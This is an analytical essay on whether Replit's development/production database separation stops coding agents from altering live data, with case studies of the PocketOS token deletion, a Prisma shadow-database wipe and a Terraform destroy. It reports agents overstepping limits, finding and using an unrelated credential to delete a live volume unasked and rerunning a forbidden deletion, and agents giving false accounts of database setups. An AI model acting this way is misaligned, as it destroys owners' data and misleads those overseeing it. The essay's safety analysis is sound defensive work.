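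The last shared databases closed 322 days after the beta opened. Replit has not published the number of apps involved. Apps whose owners had missed the warnings stopped working, but the closure ended the sharing permanently, and a broken app is easier to notice than an agent with access to the wrong data.

### Masad's claim as an argument

Masad's claim was one sentence long. Having described the deletion, he wrote that Replit had started rolling out "automatic DB dev/prod separation to prevent this categorically", as The Stack quotes him. He gave no argument, but the separation supports the claim only if something like the following is true:

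1. Changing production data takes a credential with write authority over it.
2. The agent's session holds only the credential for the development database.
3. Nothing else in the agent's reach has authority over production.
4. No other component changes production because of what the agent produced.

Therefore, the agent cannot alter live data.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a false premise. By premise 1, whoever or whatever changes production data must have a write credential. Premise 2 rules out the agent itself, premise 3 rules out a service that the agent can operate, and premise 4 rules out a component that later acts on the agent's code or files.

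All four premises are about how Replit and the app's owner have set things up. If they are true, the setup itself guarantees the protection, which could justify the word "categorically". But they have to be true of each app separately, so one password in the wrong place can make the argument fail for one customer even if it holds for all the others.

Masad may have used "this" to mean only the case where an agent deletes live data because its test commands go to the live database. Premises 1 and 2 are nearly enough to support that claim. But customers who heard that Replit had categorically prevented such deletions probably thought the agent could no longer destroy their live data by any route, which requires all four premises. Replit's documentation contradicts premise 4 as stated, because publishing applies the agent's schema changes to production. The conclusion also covers only changes,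 so it could hold even if an agent read and disclosed customers' records.

### Whether changing live data takes a credential

Premise 1 is the safest of the four. PostgreSQL requires each connection to log in as a particular account and checks that account's privileges before running a command. The published app logs in with its own `DATABASE_URL`. Even the app's owner cannot connect without a valid login.

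In the forum post *Locked out of Replit-provisioned Neon database, production app down*, a user wrote that they had accidentally changed the database password with an `ALTER ROLE` command, which edits an account, and then lost the new password. The app handled more than 1,000 active medical and legal cases. The data was intact, but neither the app nor its owner could reach it. Neon's support staff told the user that only Replit could reset the password, because Replit had created the database.

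An owner can delete the whole production database without a database password, by choosing to remove it in the Database tool's settings and confirming. Replit keeps the removed database for seven days, during which its support staff can restore it. The authority to delete the database comes from the owner's Replit login. Premise 1 is still true if "credential" includes that login, as it should, but then testing the other premises requires checking more than database passwords. An agent that could operate the owner's account would have authority over production without connecting to it.

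A person or program can also cause a change to a database without holding the credential. When a visitor creates an account on a published app, the app uses its own password to add a row to its production database. An agent that can send web requests could add a row the same way. If the app had an administrator's page with no login, the agent could delete records through it. Premise 1 is still true, since the app needs a credential, but premise 3 is false because the agent could get the app to use it.

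### Whether the agent holds only the development credential

Premise 2 is a factual claim by Replit that outsiders can only partly check. Replit says the agent "is not able to modify the production database" and that `DATABASE_URL` in the agent's sessions points to the development database. The second statement guarantees less than it seems to, because the variable only determines which database a program uses if the program follows the convention. A program can connect to any other database if it has the address and password. The live data is protected by keeping the production password out of everything the agent can read.

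Replit does not explain how the agent connects to the read replica, so it is unclear whether the agent could still reach the main database. A standard PostgreSQL replica copies the main database's accounts and passwords along with its data. If the agent's session contained the replica's full connection string, with an account that could write to the main database, the agent could replace the replica's address with the main one and delete live records. This would not be possible if Replit's own software ran the queries and returned only the results, or if the account had no write privileges. Replit has probably taken one of these precautions, because omitting both would be an obvious mistake for a company responding to this incident.

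#### Credentials that Replit or the owner left in the workspace

By Replit's own account, premise 2 was false for some older apps. When Replit moved a development database to Helium, it saved the previous connection string "for reference" as `NEON_DATABASE_URL` in Secrets, the workspace pane that holds passwords and keys. For most apps, that string connected to an old copy that nobody used. But a published app that a customer had copied from the original could still be storing live data there. To detect this problem, Replit tells owners to compare the original's saved string with the one in the published copy. If they match, the two apps share a database.

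In such a case, the original app's workspace contained a working password to another app's live data. The agent could reach that data because it can write and run code, and code in the workspace can read Secrets. It would have had to use the saved string, on purpose or by mistake, which is less likely than sending an ordinary test command to `DATABASE_URL`. Separation can thus make a harm much rarer without ruling it out. These strings stopped working when the shared databases closed on 8 June 2026.

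Owners can still give the agent access to production data. Replit warns that a `DATABASE_URL` saved by hand in Secrets overrides the correct one. An owner who copied the production string there, perhaps to look at real data while fixing a bug, would connect the whole workspace, including the agent, to production. An owner who stores live data with an outside provider, such as Supabase, and saves that connection string in Secrets under another name gives the agent the same access. Replit also warns owners not to paste the production string into a chat. It doesn't specifically mention its own agent, but the model would receive any string pasted into the agent's chat.

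One user in the thread about keeping databases in sync reported doing something close to this. They had the agent write a script that pushes development data to production, and said it worked, at least with a Neon database. The script must have had a way to write to production, but the user does not explain where the password came from or who ran the script.

#### A report of an agent changing a live database's password

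The closest thing to a direct counterexample is a post by contact1576 (2026), *Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE*, dated 2 April 2026, more than eight months after Replit launched the separation. According to its title, the agent's command locked the user out and the app was down for more than ten hours. To run that command, the agent would have needed a login to a live app's database.

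The report is weak evidence, however. The author deleted the text, leaving only the title. According to the similar report about the medical and legal app, which may describe the same event, the user ran the command. Even if the agent ran it, the database could have been an old development database on Neon that still served a published app, which would mean the app had never been separated. The incident would refute premise 2 for a properly separated app only if this was a true production database, and no public evidence shows that it was. The incident does suggest that testing for deleted rows is too narrow, since changing a password takes the app offline without deleting any records.

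#### Checks an owner can run

Replit suggests two ways to find out which database a published app uses. The first is to ask the agent, using a prompt Replit supplies. The agent should confirm that the code reads `DATABASE_URL`, that Secrets contains no other database connection, and that the newest rows in production match the live app.

The agent's answer is poor evidence by itself of whether an app's development and production databases are separate. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes trying for months to get the agent to remember that the app's development data was on Helium and its production data on Neon. Although the user had written this in the project's standing instructions, the agent kept claiming that the two environments shared a database. When challenged, it generated an apology that attributed the error to a plausible assumption.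 The user also blamed Replit for connecting to the wrong production database, which took eight hours to fix.

The second way does not depend on the agent. The owner creates a record in the live app, such as a new account, and looks for it in the production database. The owner then compares the connection string in the production database's settings with the one the published app uses. For most apps, both should contain the same identifier, which begins with `ep-`. If the identifiers match, the published app is using its production database. Checking that the new record is missing from the development database would also make sense, though Replit's steps do not include this.

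These checks show where the published app keeps its data. They show less about what the agent can do, because an app can use the right database while the workspace holds a second password to it. To test premise 2 directly, an owner could publish a throwaway app with a few invented customers and try to damage its production data from an agent's session. The owner would first list every environment variable and search the project's files for connection strings, then have the agent send a `DELETE` command through its access to production.

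The source of the refusal matters in the second step. If the agent replies that it is not allowed to delete production data, the test shows only that the model followed its instructions this time. A PostgreSQL error about a read-only transaction is much better evidence, provided it comes from the database's own output and not from the agent's summary. The owner could also use the PostgreSQL function `has_table_privilege` to check whether an account may delete from a given table. If it returned true on the replica, the same account could probably delete from the main database too, and the protection would depend on keeping the agent from connecting there.

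Such a test covers one app on one day, and Replit can change its software at any time. Replit could provide wider confirmation by publishing how the agent's production access works, including which account it uses and where the password is stored. An independent security team could also provide it by trying, with permission, to make the agent write to production. A determined attempt is more informative than months of ordinary use, in which the agent may never have had a reason to look for another password.

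Premise 2 is probably true for an app created since December 2025 whose owner has put no other database credentials in the workspace. Replit states it plainly, the design is consistent with it, and being wrong about it would be especially embarrassing for Replit after the 2025 deletion. For older apps, and for owners who keep live data with another provider, the only safe way to check is to look through Secrets and the code.

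## Publishing: how a change made in development reaches live data

An agent with no production password can still change live data if another program later applies or runs what the agent made in development. Owners want this, because customers can't use a new feature until it reaches production. Premise 4, that no other component changes production because of what the agent produced, is therefore false for any app that its owner keeps updating. How much harm this allows depends on what a publish can destroy and who can stop it. Schema changes go through a comparison, a trial run and the owner's approval. Code changes get much lighter checks, and the code then runs with the production password.

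### How a schema change reaches production

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, publishing updates the structure, or schema, of the production database with the changes the agent made in development, such as added or deleted columns. A *migration* is the set of commands that changes a database from one schema to another. Publishing does not copy rows, except for an optional copy of the development data at the first publish. If that data included a test administrator with an easily guessed password, the account would also work on the live site.

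Replit generates the migration with drizzle-kit, Drizzle's command-line tool. Normally, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify, drizzle-kit reads a schema from the app's code, compares it with a previously saved snapshot, and generates SQL commands for the differences. Replit's version instead compares the development and production databases at the time of publishing. The app can therefore be in any programming language, and the migration includes only the final differences, however many times the agent changed a table during development.

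Plushcap describes this approach as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same commands. No language model is involved at this step, so a misreading by the agent cannot add a stray deletion to the migration. But the agent does shape the development schema, and drizzle-kit generates the commands that make production match it. Under the current arrangement, if Lemkin's agent had only emptied the development copy of his table of executives, the next publish would have left the live table alone, since both schemas would still have contained it. If the agent had dropped the development copy and nobody had noticed, the next publish would have generated a command to drop the live table.

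Replit would not run that command immediately. It flags changes that could remove data and tries the migration on a *database branch*, a writable copy of production taken at one moment that then changes independently. The owner can open a *publish preview*, a temporary version of the updated app that uses the migrated copy, and the live database does not change until the owner approves. A Replit help page says that migrations run "automatically during build", which probably refers to the step after approval.

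The warning and the trial run catch different mistakes, as Replit's list of risky changes makes clear once PostgreSQL's behaviour is added to it.

| Change in development | Effect of the migration on a live table with rows in it | Where the owner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a column or a table | Deletes its contents, with no error | Warning before approval |
| Rename a column, without confirming the rename at publishing | Deletes the old column's contents, with no error | Question about the rename |
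| Change a column from text to numbers | Fails if any entry cannot become a number | Trial run |
| Add a required column with no default value | Fails, because existing rows have no value for it | Trial run |
| Require every value in a column to be unique | Fails if two rows share a value | Trial run |
| Delete rows but keep the table | None | Live data is unaffected |

If a migration fails in the trial run, it fails on the copy and the live data survives. The trial run doesn't protect against a deletion, because dropping a column that contains data is a valid command that works on the copy just as it would on the live table. Preventing the loss then depends on the warning, the preview and the owner's response.

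### A renamed column

Suppose an app has a table of 1,200 customers with a column called `phone`, and the agent renames it `phone_number` in development and updates the code to match. At the next publish, production still has `phone`. One command would bring it into line:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO phone_number;
```

PostgreSQL changes the column's name and leaves its contents in place, so all 1,200 numbers survive. These two commands would also bring it into line:

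```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone_number text;
```

Here PostgreSQL deletes the column and the 1,200 numbers in it, then creates an empty column with the new name. Reversing the order would still lose the numbers, because neither command copies them to the new column.

Renaming the column and replacing the customers' phone numbers with an unrelated column both produce the same schema, so a program that compares schemas cannot tell which one the agent meant to do. Only the agent's commands and its conversation with the owner would show that, and the comparison uses neither. drizzle-kit therefore prompts a person in ambiguous cases. Mintlify's guide says that drizzle-kit's prompts and comparisons handle about 95% of edge cases such as renames and deletions, but it doesn't explain the source of that figure. Replit advises owners to "confirm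 the rename when Publish asks, or the data is dropped".

The outcome therefore depends on the owner's answer, and the wrong answer can look harmless. One user reports that the same dialog, when used for tables, has an option labelled "Create new table". If the options for columns have similar labels, an owner who has never seen `phone_number` might well choose to create it. Replit's separate warning about removed data should then appear, and it may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

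Experienced engineers often avoid the ambiguity by adding the new column, copying the numbers across with `UPDATE customers SET phone_number = phone;`, and dropping the old column in a later release. Comparing schemas can't produce the copying step, because copying changes rows, not the schema. Someone has to run that step on production by hand, or the published app has to run it.

Even a correct rename can briefly break the app. The old code keeps looking for `phone` until Replit switches the app's address to the new version. Replit says it sometimes stops the app while applying database changes to prevent this sort of conflict.

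### What the migration leaves out

The migration covers tables, columns, indexes, constraints, views and row-level security policies (rules about which rows an account may see or change). According to Replit, it does not copy functions or procedures (routines stored in the database), triggers (which run such routines automatically when data changes), domains (data types with a rule attached) or grants (commands that give an account a privilege). It has limited support for roles, PostgreSQL's term for accounts.

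Some of these protect data. For example, an owner might ask the agent to make deleted customers recoverable, and the agent might create an archive table and a trigger that copies each customer there before deletion. This works in development, but publishing carries over the table without the trigger, so customers deleted from the live app are lost, and the owner finds the archive empty when they try to recover one. Similarly, if the agent revoked an account's permission to delete records in development, the production account would keep that permission.

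Owners can add the missing pieces through the production database's SQL console, though Replit describes this route as unsupported. Changing production by hand creates another problem because the comparison treats the development schema as correct. If an owner adds a column only to production, drizzle-kit should propose removing it at the next publish. Quickbase, whose customers also build apps without much code, warns in *Publish changes between environments* that direct edits to production can lead to overwritten changes and permanent data loss. It recommends making all structural changes in development.

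### Users' reports of publishing conflicts

Forum posts by Replit's users are the main public evidence of how the schema comparison works in practice. The posts are unverified, and Replit may since have fixed some of the faults they describe.

In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reported that publishing would drop the `idempotency_key` column from three tables, one of which held 30 items. Apps use an idempotency key to recognise repeated requests, so that a customer who clicks twice does not pay twice. The user said the columns still existed in development and blamed a stale copy of the schema inside Replit's publishing system. Only Replit could confirm this, and the user was still waiting nine days after emailing its support staff. The approval step protected the data, but only because the user knew what the columns were for.

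In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 had the opposite fear and was "pretty sure" that publishing would go ahead and break the data. The user wanted to turn a plain text field into one that accepts only values from a fixed list. Normally this user would prepare a script to convert the existing entries at the same moment as the code changed, but saw no way to do that on Replit. A failed migration seems more likely than broken data, because PostgreSQL refuses to convert a column if any entry does not match the list. Either way, the complaint is justified, because comparing schemas cannot show that "V.I.P." and "vip" should become the same entry.

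The comparison can also fail. *Failed to check for database diff* describes a user who could not republish an app because the check crashed. Guessing that the database was too big, the user dropped every production table that looked unused, which cut the count from 993 to 630. The check still crashed, and the user rebuilt tables until there were 989. Rebuilding a table restores its structure but not its rows, so any important data in the dropped tables would have been lost. In *Can't republish*, a thread about the same error, a reply said that there was no documented way to skip the check and suggested running migrations outside Replit's process.

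None of these users reported that an approved publish had destroyed live data. They either could not publish or did not trust what would happen if they did. But when a safety check blocks people for days, some of them turn to changing production by hand, without a trial run or warning.

### Code that runs with the production password

According to Replit, publishing has five stages and usually takes a minute or two. Replit sets up the servers and production database, scans for security problems, builds the app, packages it, and switches the app's address to the new version. The scan can block a publish if it finds problems such as unsafe dependencies (packages with known flaws) or exposed passwords. It is unlikely to flag code that deletes customer records, because many apps need such code.

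Once published, the agent's code connects to the production database with the production `DATABASE_URL`. The agent never sees that password, but its code can do whatever the password allows. Consider a routine that the agent adds so that each test begins with the same data:

```sql
TRUNCATE customers;
INSERT INTO customers (name, phone_number)
VALUES ('Test Customer', '555-0100');
```

Suppose an app runs code at every start that empties the customer table with `TRUNCATE` and then inserts one Test Customer. In development this is harmless and even useful, but in the published app it replaces 1,200 customers with the Test Customer. The development and production schemas are identical, so comparing them produces no migration and no warning. Restoring the database without removing the code would bring the customers back only until the app next started.

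An agent has a plausible reason to put such a routine in an app, because data added in development may not reach production. In *Database Sync after deployment*, a user was worried because data they thought had been loaded was missing from production. A reply suggested that the rows had been added in development and stayed there. *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* includes a similar case, in which the agent said it had been writing to the development database all along. If an app needs a list of countries or product categories to work, the simplest way to get it into production is for the app to load it on starting. Clearing the table first, to avoid duplicates, is a common shortcut. This is harmless for a list of countries, but it deletes customer records if the agent does the same to a table of customers.

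A published app can also change the production schema when it starts. A user in the support thread had set their app to run a script at start-up that applied their own migration files to production. Development had 84 tables and production had 71, and the script was meant to create the missing 13. The user had set an option called `ignoreDatabaseMigrations` and asked whether Replit would still run its own commands if they clicked Submit in the conflict dialog. Either way, the script did not need the approval that Replit asks for at publishing. A careless script could delete live tables every time the app started. For example, Mintlify's guide lists a `--force` option for `drizzle-kit push` that automatically approves every command that loses data, and a start-up script could run that command.

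The forum posts contain no confirmed case of a published Replit app emptying its own tables. The closest is *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, which reports that the agent deleted a customer's data twice, the second time by rerunning the earlier deletion after being told never to do it again. One person who replied suspected that the app was still using its development database in production, and another blamed vague prompting. A deletion left in the published code could also be the cause, because telling the agent to stop has no effect on code that is already running. The post gives too little detail to choose between these explanations.

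#### Limiting what the published code can do

Code can check where it is running before it deletes anything. Replit sets the variable `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT` to 1 in the published app, so a reset routine could refuse to run when it finds that value. A similar variable, `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT`, can have the value `production` in the workspace as well. Checking that variable instead could block the reset in development, and the agent might then remove the check as a bug. The agent can also edit a correct check later.

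Limiting the permissions of the app's database account would be a stronger protection. Replit's sample connection string for a production database logs in as `neondb_owner`. If the published app uses this account, and the account owns the tables, as its name suggests, the app can empty or drop any of them. An account with permission only to read, add and edit rows would get an error if it ran `TRUNCATE`, and the customer records would survive. This protection would not depend on the agent's behavior, because the agent's code could not give the account more privileges. Many apps need to delete individual rows, though, and an account with that permission could still delete them all. The app's owner would also have to set up the account by hand in production, since publishing does not carry grants over. Few owners without database experience would know to do this.

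Without premise 4, and if the other premises hold, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent cannot alter live data until somebody publishes its work. This is still valuable, because Lemkin's agent destroyed live data during a working session, whereas a similar mistake today would reach live data only if it were still in the project at the next publish. But publishing covers the whole project, so an owner who publishes a spelling correction also releases everything else the agent has changed since the last publish, such as a half-finished reset routine.

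Replit could fairly answer that this is not a failure of separation, since code written by human programmers also runs with production passwords. Many companies deal with that risk by having a second engineer read each change before release, but many of Replit's customers have nobody who could review the code.

### Approval by someone who cannot read SQL

An owner who cannot read SQL may approve a migration without understanding it. If they ask the agent whether to proceed, they rely on the same model whose mistakes the check is meant to catch. They may also stop paying attention after many harmless migrations, as people do with warnings that are usually false alarms.

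The best reply is that owners can test the app instead of reading SQL. In the renamed-column example, an owner who opened the customer list in a preview would find every phone number blank and could refuse the migration. If the start-up routine ran against the copy, a preview would expose that too, because the owner would see one customer instead of 1,200. Owners are better than most database engineers at judging whether their own apps work.

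Testing an app is weaker against damage that is partial or out of sight. Suppose the agent's code reformats phone numbers and ruins the foreign ones, which belong to 60 of the 1,200 customers. An owner who checked ten customers at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing a bad number:

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

They would have to check nearly 60 to have a 95% chance. Browsing would not reveal a missing `idempotency_key`, because the key never appears on a page, so the app would look fine until somebody paid twice.

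A count would help with both problems. Users can understand "This will delete 1,200 phone numbers" without knowing SQL. Replit's warning apparently includes a similar count, since the user who reported the dropped columns quoted a figure of 30 items for one table. Comparing the number of filled-in entries in every column before and after a trial run would catch lost values even in columns that nobody looks at, though it would miss values that the code changed without deleting.

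The preview is also optional, and Replit offers it after validating a migration. An owner whose update changes only code may not be offered one, and would then lack the most useful check when the comparison finds nothing.

### The promised staging environments

In July 2025 Masad also promised staging environments. Digital Watch reported shortly afterwards that the split came "with staging and rollback options". Replit's current documentation describes the temporary preview but no permanent staging environment. The preview serves some of the same purposes, so Masad's promise was partly kept.

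By April 2026, users in a forum thread called *A QA staging environment for safer releases* were asking for a third environment with its own passwords and a stable address, where a team could test payments and other connected services before a release. One user said that testing in development became a nightmare when someone else was still changing the app. Another said there was no way to release an update to active users "without risking the biscuit". Quickbase already has a testing environment between development and production.

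One user who replied, who worked alone and could not code, found that the agent tended to avoid investigating faults in production and kept returning to development, even when the fault existed only in the live app. The user argued that a staging environment would let the agent work freely on something that behaved like production, and the owner could then release the result. This is a good argument for staging, which would remove a reason to give the agent more access to the live app.

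Staging could also catch faults that a short preview misses. If the agent wrote a routine that deletes inactive customers every night, an owner who tried the preview for ten minutes in the afternoon would not see it run, but a staging copy left up for a week would run it seven times. The owner would notice a fault only if the copy contained customers whom the routine wrongly counted as inactive, and a database of recently created test accounts probably would not contain any.

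## Credentials and storage shared between environments

A permanent staging environment would catch more faults than a short preview, but calling an environment "staging" does not isolate it from production. In April 2026 a coding agent working in staging deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, nobody had published the agent's work or told it to touch live data. The agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file.

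PocketOS did not run on Replit, but its case bears on premise 3 of the argument behind Masad's claim. That premise is that nothing else within the agent's reach has authority over production. An owner can give the agent the right database password and still leave other credentials, disks or accounts within its reach. If any of these can change production, the agent's environment extends to production, whatever the owner calls it.

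### How the PocketOS agent deleted a live database

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, an app-hosting company, stored PocketOS's database on a *volume*, a disk that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts.

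On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which probably means that a service had rejected a password or key. It settled on deleting a Railway volume as the fix, which nobody had asked for. It then searched for a token that would allow this and found one that Crane had created to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers find an app. The agent sent the token to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, with this request:

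```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume. According to Crane, the call took nine seconds, needed no confirmation, and destroyed both the live database and the volume's backups. The request contains only an identifier, without the word "staging" or "production", so even a reviewer would have had to look up the identifier to see what the request would delete.

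The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He had also asked the agent for an explanation and posted its reply, which listed the rules the agent had broken. The reply also stated that the agent had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the identifier. This is generated text, like the confession Lemkin received, and it leaves open whether one volume served both environments or the agent picked the production volume's identifier by mistake. Railway calls the deleted volume a production volume, which fits either explanation. Separate volumes would have prevented the loss only if the two environments had been sharing one.

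| Part of PocketOS's setup | Was it separate from production? |
|---|---|
| The agent's task | Yes, the agent was working in staging |
| The token | No, it had authority over the whole Railway account |
| The volume | Unclear, but the deleted one held live data |
| The volume's own backups | No, deleting the volume removed them too |
| Railway's offsite disaster backups | Yes, though Crane did not know whether they could help |

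### Whether a narrower token would have helped

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited authority, and that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputed part of this in its account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS's token had the broadest of several available scopes, and that "the right scope existed" but the token creation process had not made the choice obvious.

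According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only for one environment in one project. If the file had contained a project token for staging, Railway would probably have refused to delete a production volume.

But Crane had made the token to manage domains, and an app's public address normally belongs to its production environment, so a staging token could not have done the job. A project token for production could have, but Railway's token types differ in which resources they cover, and none of the three that customers create in the dashboard is limited to particular actions. A token for changing production's domains could apparently also delete production's volume. Crane's complaint about operations is therefore valid, and it matters more here than his mistake about environments.

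In the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the user dimau asked for a read-only token so that an agent could inspect production without damaging it. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that the user should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS's agent already had a similar instruction.

Tokens can be limited by action. In August, Qovery (2026), another hosting company, announced tokens that let customers choose each permitted action, because a role that lets someone modify an environment often lets them delete it too. With a token limited to managing web addresses, PocketOS's agent could only have broken those addresses, which is bad but easy to undo.

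In the Railway thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer wrote that people should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key in a random file. That is sound advice, but people can only follow it if they know which keys are production keys. Crane says he thought of the token as one for domains, because that was what he used it for, and would never have stored it if he had known what it could do.

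Crane also wants services to require confirmation before a destructive operation. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would probably not stop an agent, because an agent that can look up a volume's identifier can also look up its name. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, is better as long as the agent cannot read the messages.

### Whether PocketOS recovered its data

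Crane's first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, suggested the loss was permanent. PocketOS had reverted to a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not tell Crane whether anything newer survived. Some coverage reported only this much. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, for example, called the episode "a full data-loss event".

Crane posted on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data again. Crane had been publicly furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers, so his agreement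 is good evidence that the recovery was complete or close to it.

Crane and Cooper both say the restore took 30 minutes. That counts from when the two were in direct contact, but PocketOS had been without its recent data since Friday afternoon.

Railway attributes the recovery to offsite disaster backups that it keeps for every customer. The API call had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Customers could not have counted on this recovery. Another customer's volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days earlier, and in the thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee told them that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

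So Railway had put the safeguard on only one of the two routes to the same destructive action, the one that people use. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to close this gap. Such gaps matter more with agents, which often work through an API and may never open the dashboard.

According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026), the company changed the API within days so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them in the meantime. Abdelwahab added that Railway now delays deleting the backups too, and promised to re-examine how customers choose a token's scope.

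The delay is an improvement because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it is short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the recovery period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before many small businesses reopen. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends an offsite copy.

Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server. MCP is a standard way of giving AI tools access to other services. With Railway's server, the customer chooses which projects the agent can manage, and no long-lived token stays on the disk. Abdelwahab wrote that the server offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools limits the agent only to what those tools do, and some of them might be destructive. It also doesn't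 protect a token that is already in a file.

### A live database used as a scratch database

PocketOS's agent used a credential that nobody meant it to have. In July 2026, another developer deliberately gave an agent access to a live database, and the agent passed the database's address to a program that erases any database whose address it receives.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and identifies the developer as the Reddit user Alone_Ad_3375. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running Claude Opus 5 and repairing the schema of a personal project whose database was on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting company. The developer said they had tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it and lost the entire database "within 10 mins", which had never happened with the weaker models they had used to build the project.

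The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma, like Drizzle, is a tool for managing databases in JavaScript projects, and this command compares two versions of a schema. Prisma can work out a version by running all of the project's past migrations on an empty, disposable database, which it calls a *shadow database*. It usually creates and deletes this database automatically, but some hosting companies do not allow that, so the user supplies the address of one through `--shadow-database-url`.

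Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of the run without asking for confirmation. If the shadow database option contains the live database's address, the command erases the live data to compare two descriptions of it. The agent supplied the production address there, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. A reviewer would see the word "diff" in the command, which usually means a harmless comparison.

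Accounts of the damage differ slightly. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog, describes empty tables, while the AI Incident Database describes dropped tables. Both may be right, since Prisma can rebuild the tables from the migration history after dropping them. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reported that the same mistake on Railway left all 37 tables in place but empty. The AI Incident Database adds that the Supabase developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov (2026) similarly reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news article, that backups saved only part of the data.

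According to Antipov's headline, the model mistook the production environment for a test one, but the evidence doesn't show whether it did. It may have treated the live database as a test copy, or it may have known that the database was live and missed what the option does to it.

People make this mistake too. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reported wiping a live database with the same option on 22 May. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, by bushmasterhtps, and *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, by azarapersi, describe the same error. None of the three users blames an agent, though a user whose agent typed the command might still write "I ran". Either way, the option would have been unsafe even with a more careful model.

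Madden concludes that these losses are failures of tools. In another case he cites, a request about a single schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file contained the production address and the tool did not check it. His company has an interest in this diagnosis, since the post promotes Prisma 8, a new version that needs no shadow database and has no command for resetting one. Those changes do prevent this particular accident.

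Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and won't run a migration that starts from a different version. Madden says this stops migrations aimed at the wrong database, but it should do so only when the two databases are at different versions. The marker doesn't identify the environment, so if development and production are both at version 12, a migration from 12 to 13 would pass the check on either, and an agent with the wrong database address could apply it to live data.

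Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the database credentials from opening its own connection. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations on request, so that the agent holds an authentication token instead of the database password. PocketOS's agent also held only an authentication token, so whether Prisma's change helps depends on what its token allows besides running migrations.

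### Folders and files that reach outside one environment

Environments can be linked without sharing a password. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Alexey Grigorev wanted to host a new website on an existing site's infrastructure to save money and trouble. Claude advised against it. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers and databases to match a written description and lists everything it manages in a *state file*.

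Grigorev forgot to supply the state file at first, so Terraform created duplicates. He then supplied it and expected the agent to continue removing the duplicates. Instead the agent ran Terraform's destroy operation. The agent's task concerned only the new site, but the state file covered both sites, so Terraform destroyed both, including a database with two and a half years of records and its backup snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the sites, restored the data within about a day.

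Ordinary folders can have the same problem. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. The deletion reportedly went through *directory junctions*, which are Windows links that make a folder in one place appear inside another. If `project\data` is a junction to `D:\photos`, a program that deletes everything under `project` will also delete the photos if it follows junctions instead of removing only the links. A rule that limits an agent to `project` protects the photos only if the software resolves each path to its real location before checking it.

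### Outside databases and live keys in a Replit app

Replit avoids some of these problems by default. Its agent works in a hosted workspace, so it won't come across an old token in a forgotten folder on the owner's laptop. A credential for another service normally gets into the workspace because the owner added it or asked the agent to. This happens often, since most useful apps need to connect to other services.

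Replit separates development from production only in the databases it supplies. If an owner keeps customer records on Supabase, with the connection string in Secrets, the preview and the published app may share one database, as Lemkin's did. The owner would also lose most of the checks at publishing, because Replit compares only its own development and production databases. If the agent dropped a column from the Supabase database, the change would be live at once, without a trial run or a request for approval. To prevent this, the owner would have to create a second outside database for development.

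A connection string in the code causes a different problem. Unlike `DATABASE_URL`, an address in the code is the same in the workspace and the published app:

```js
// Same database in the preview and in the published app
connect("postgresql://owner:PASSWORD@ep-example.neon.tech/app");

// A different database in each, by default
connect(process.env.DATABASE_URL);
```

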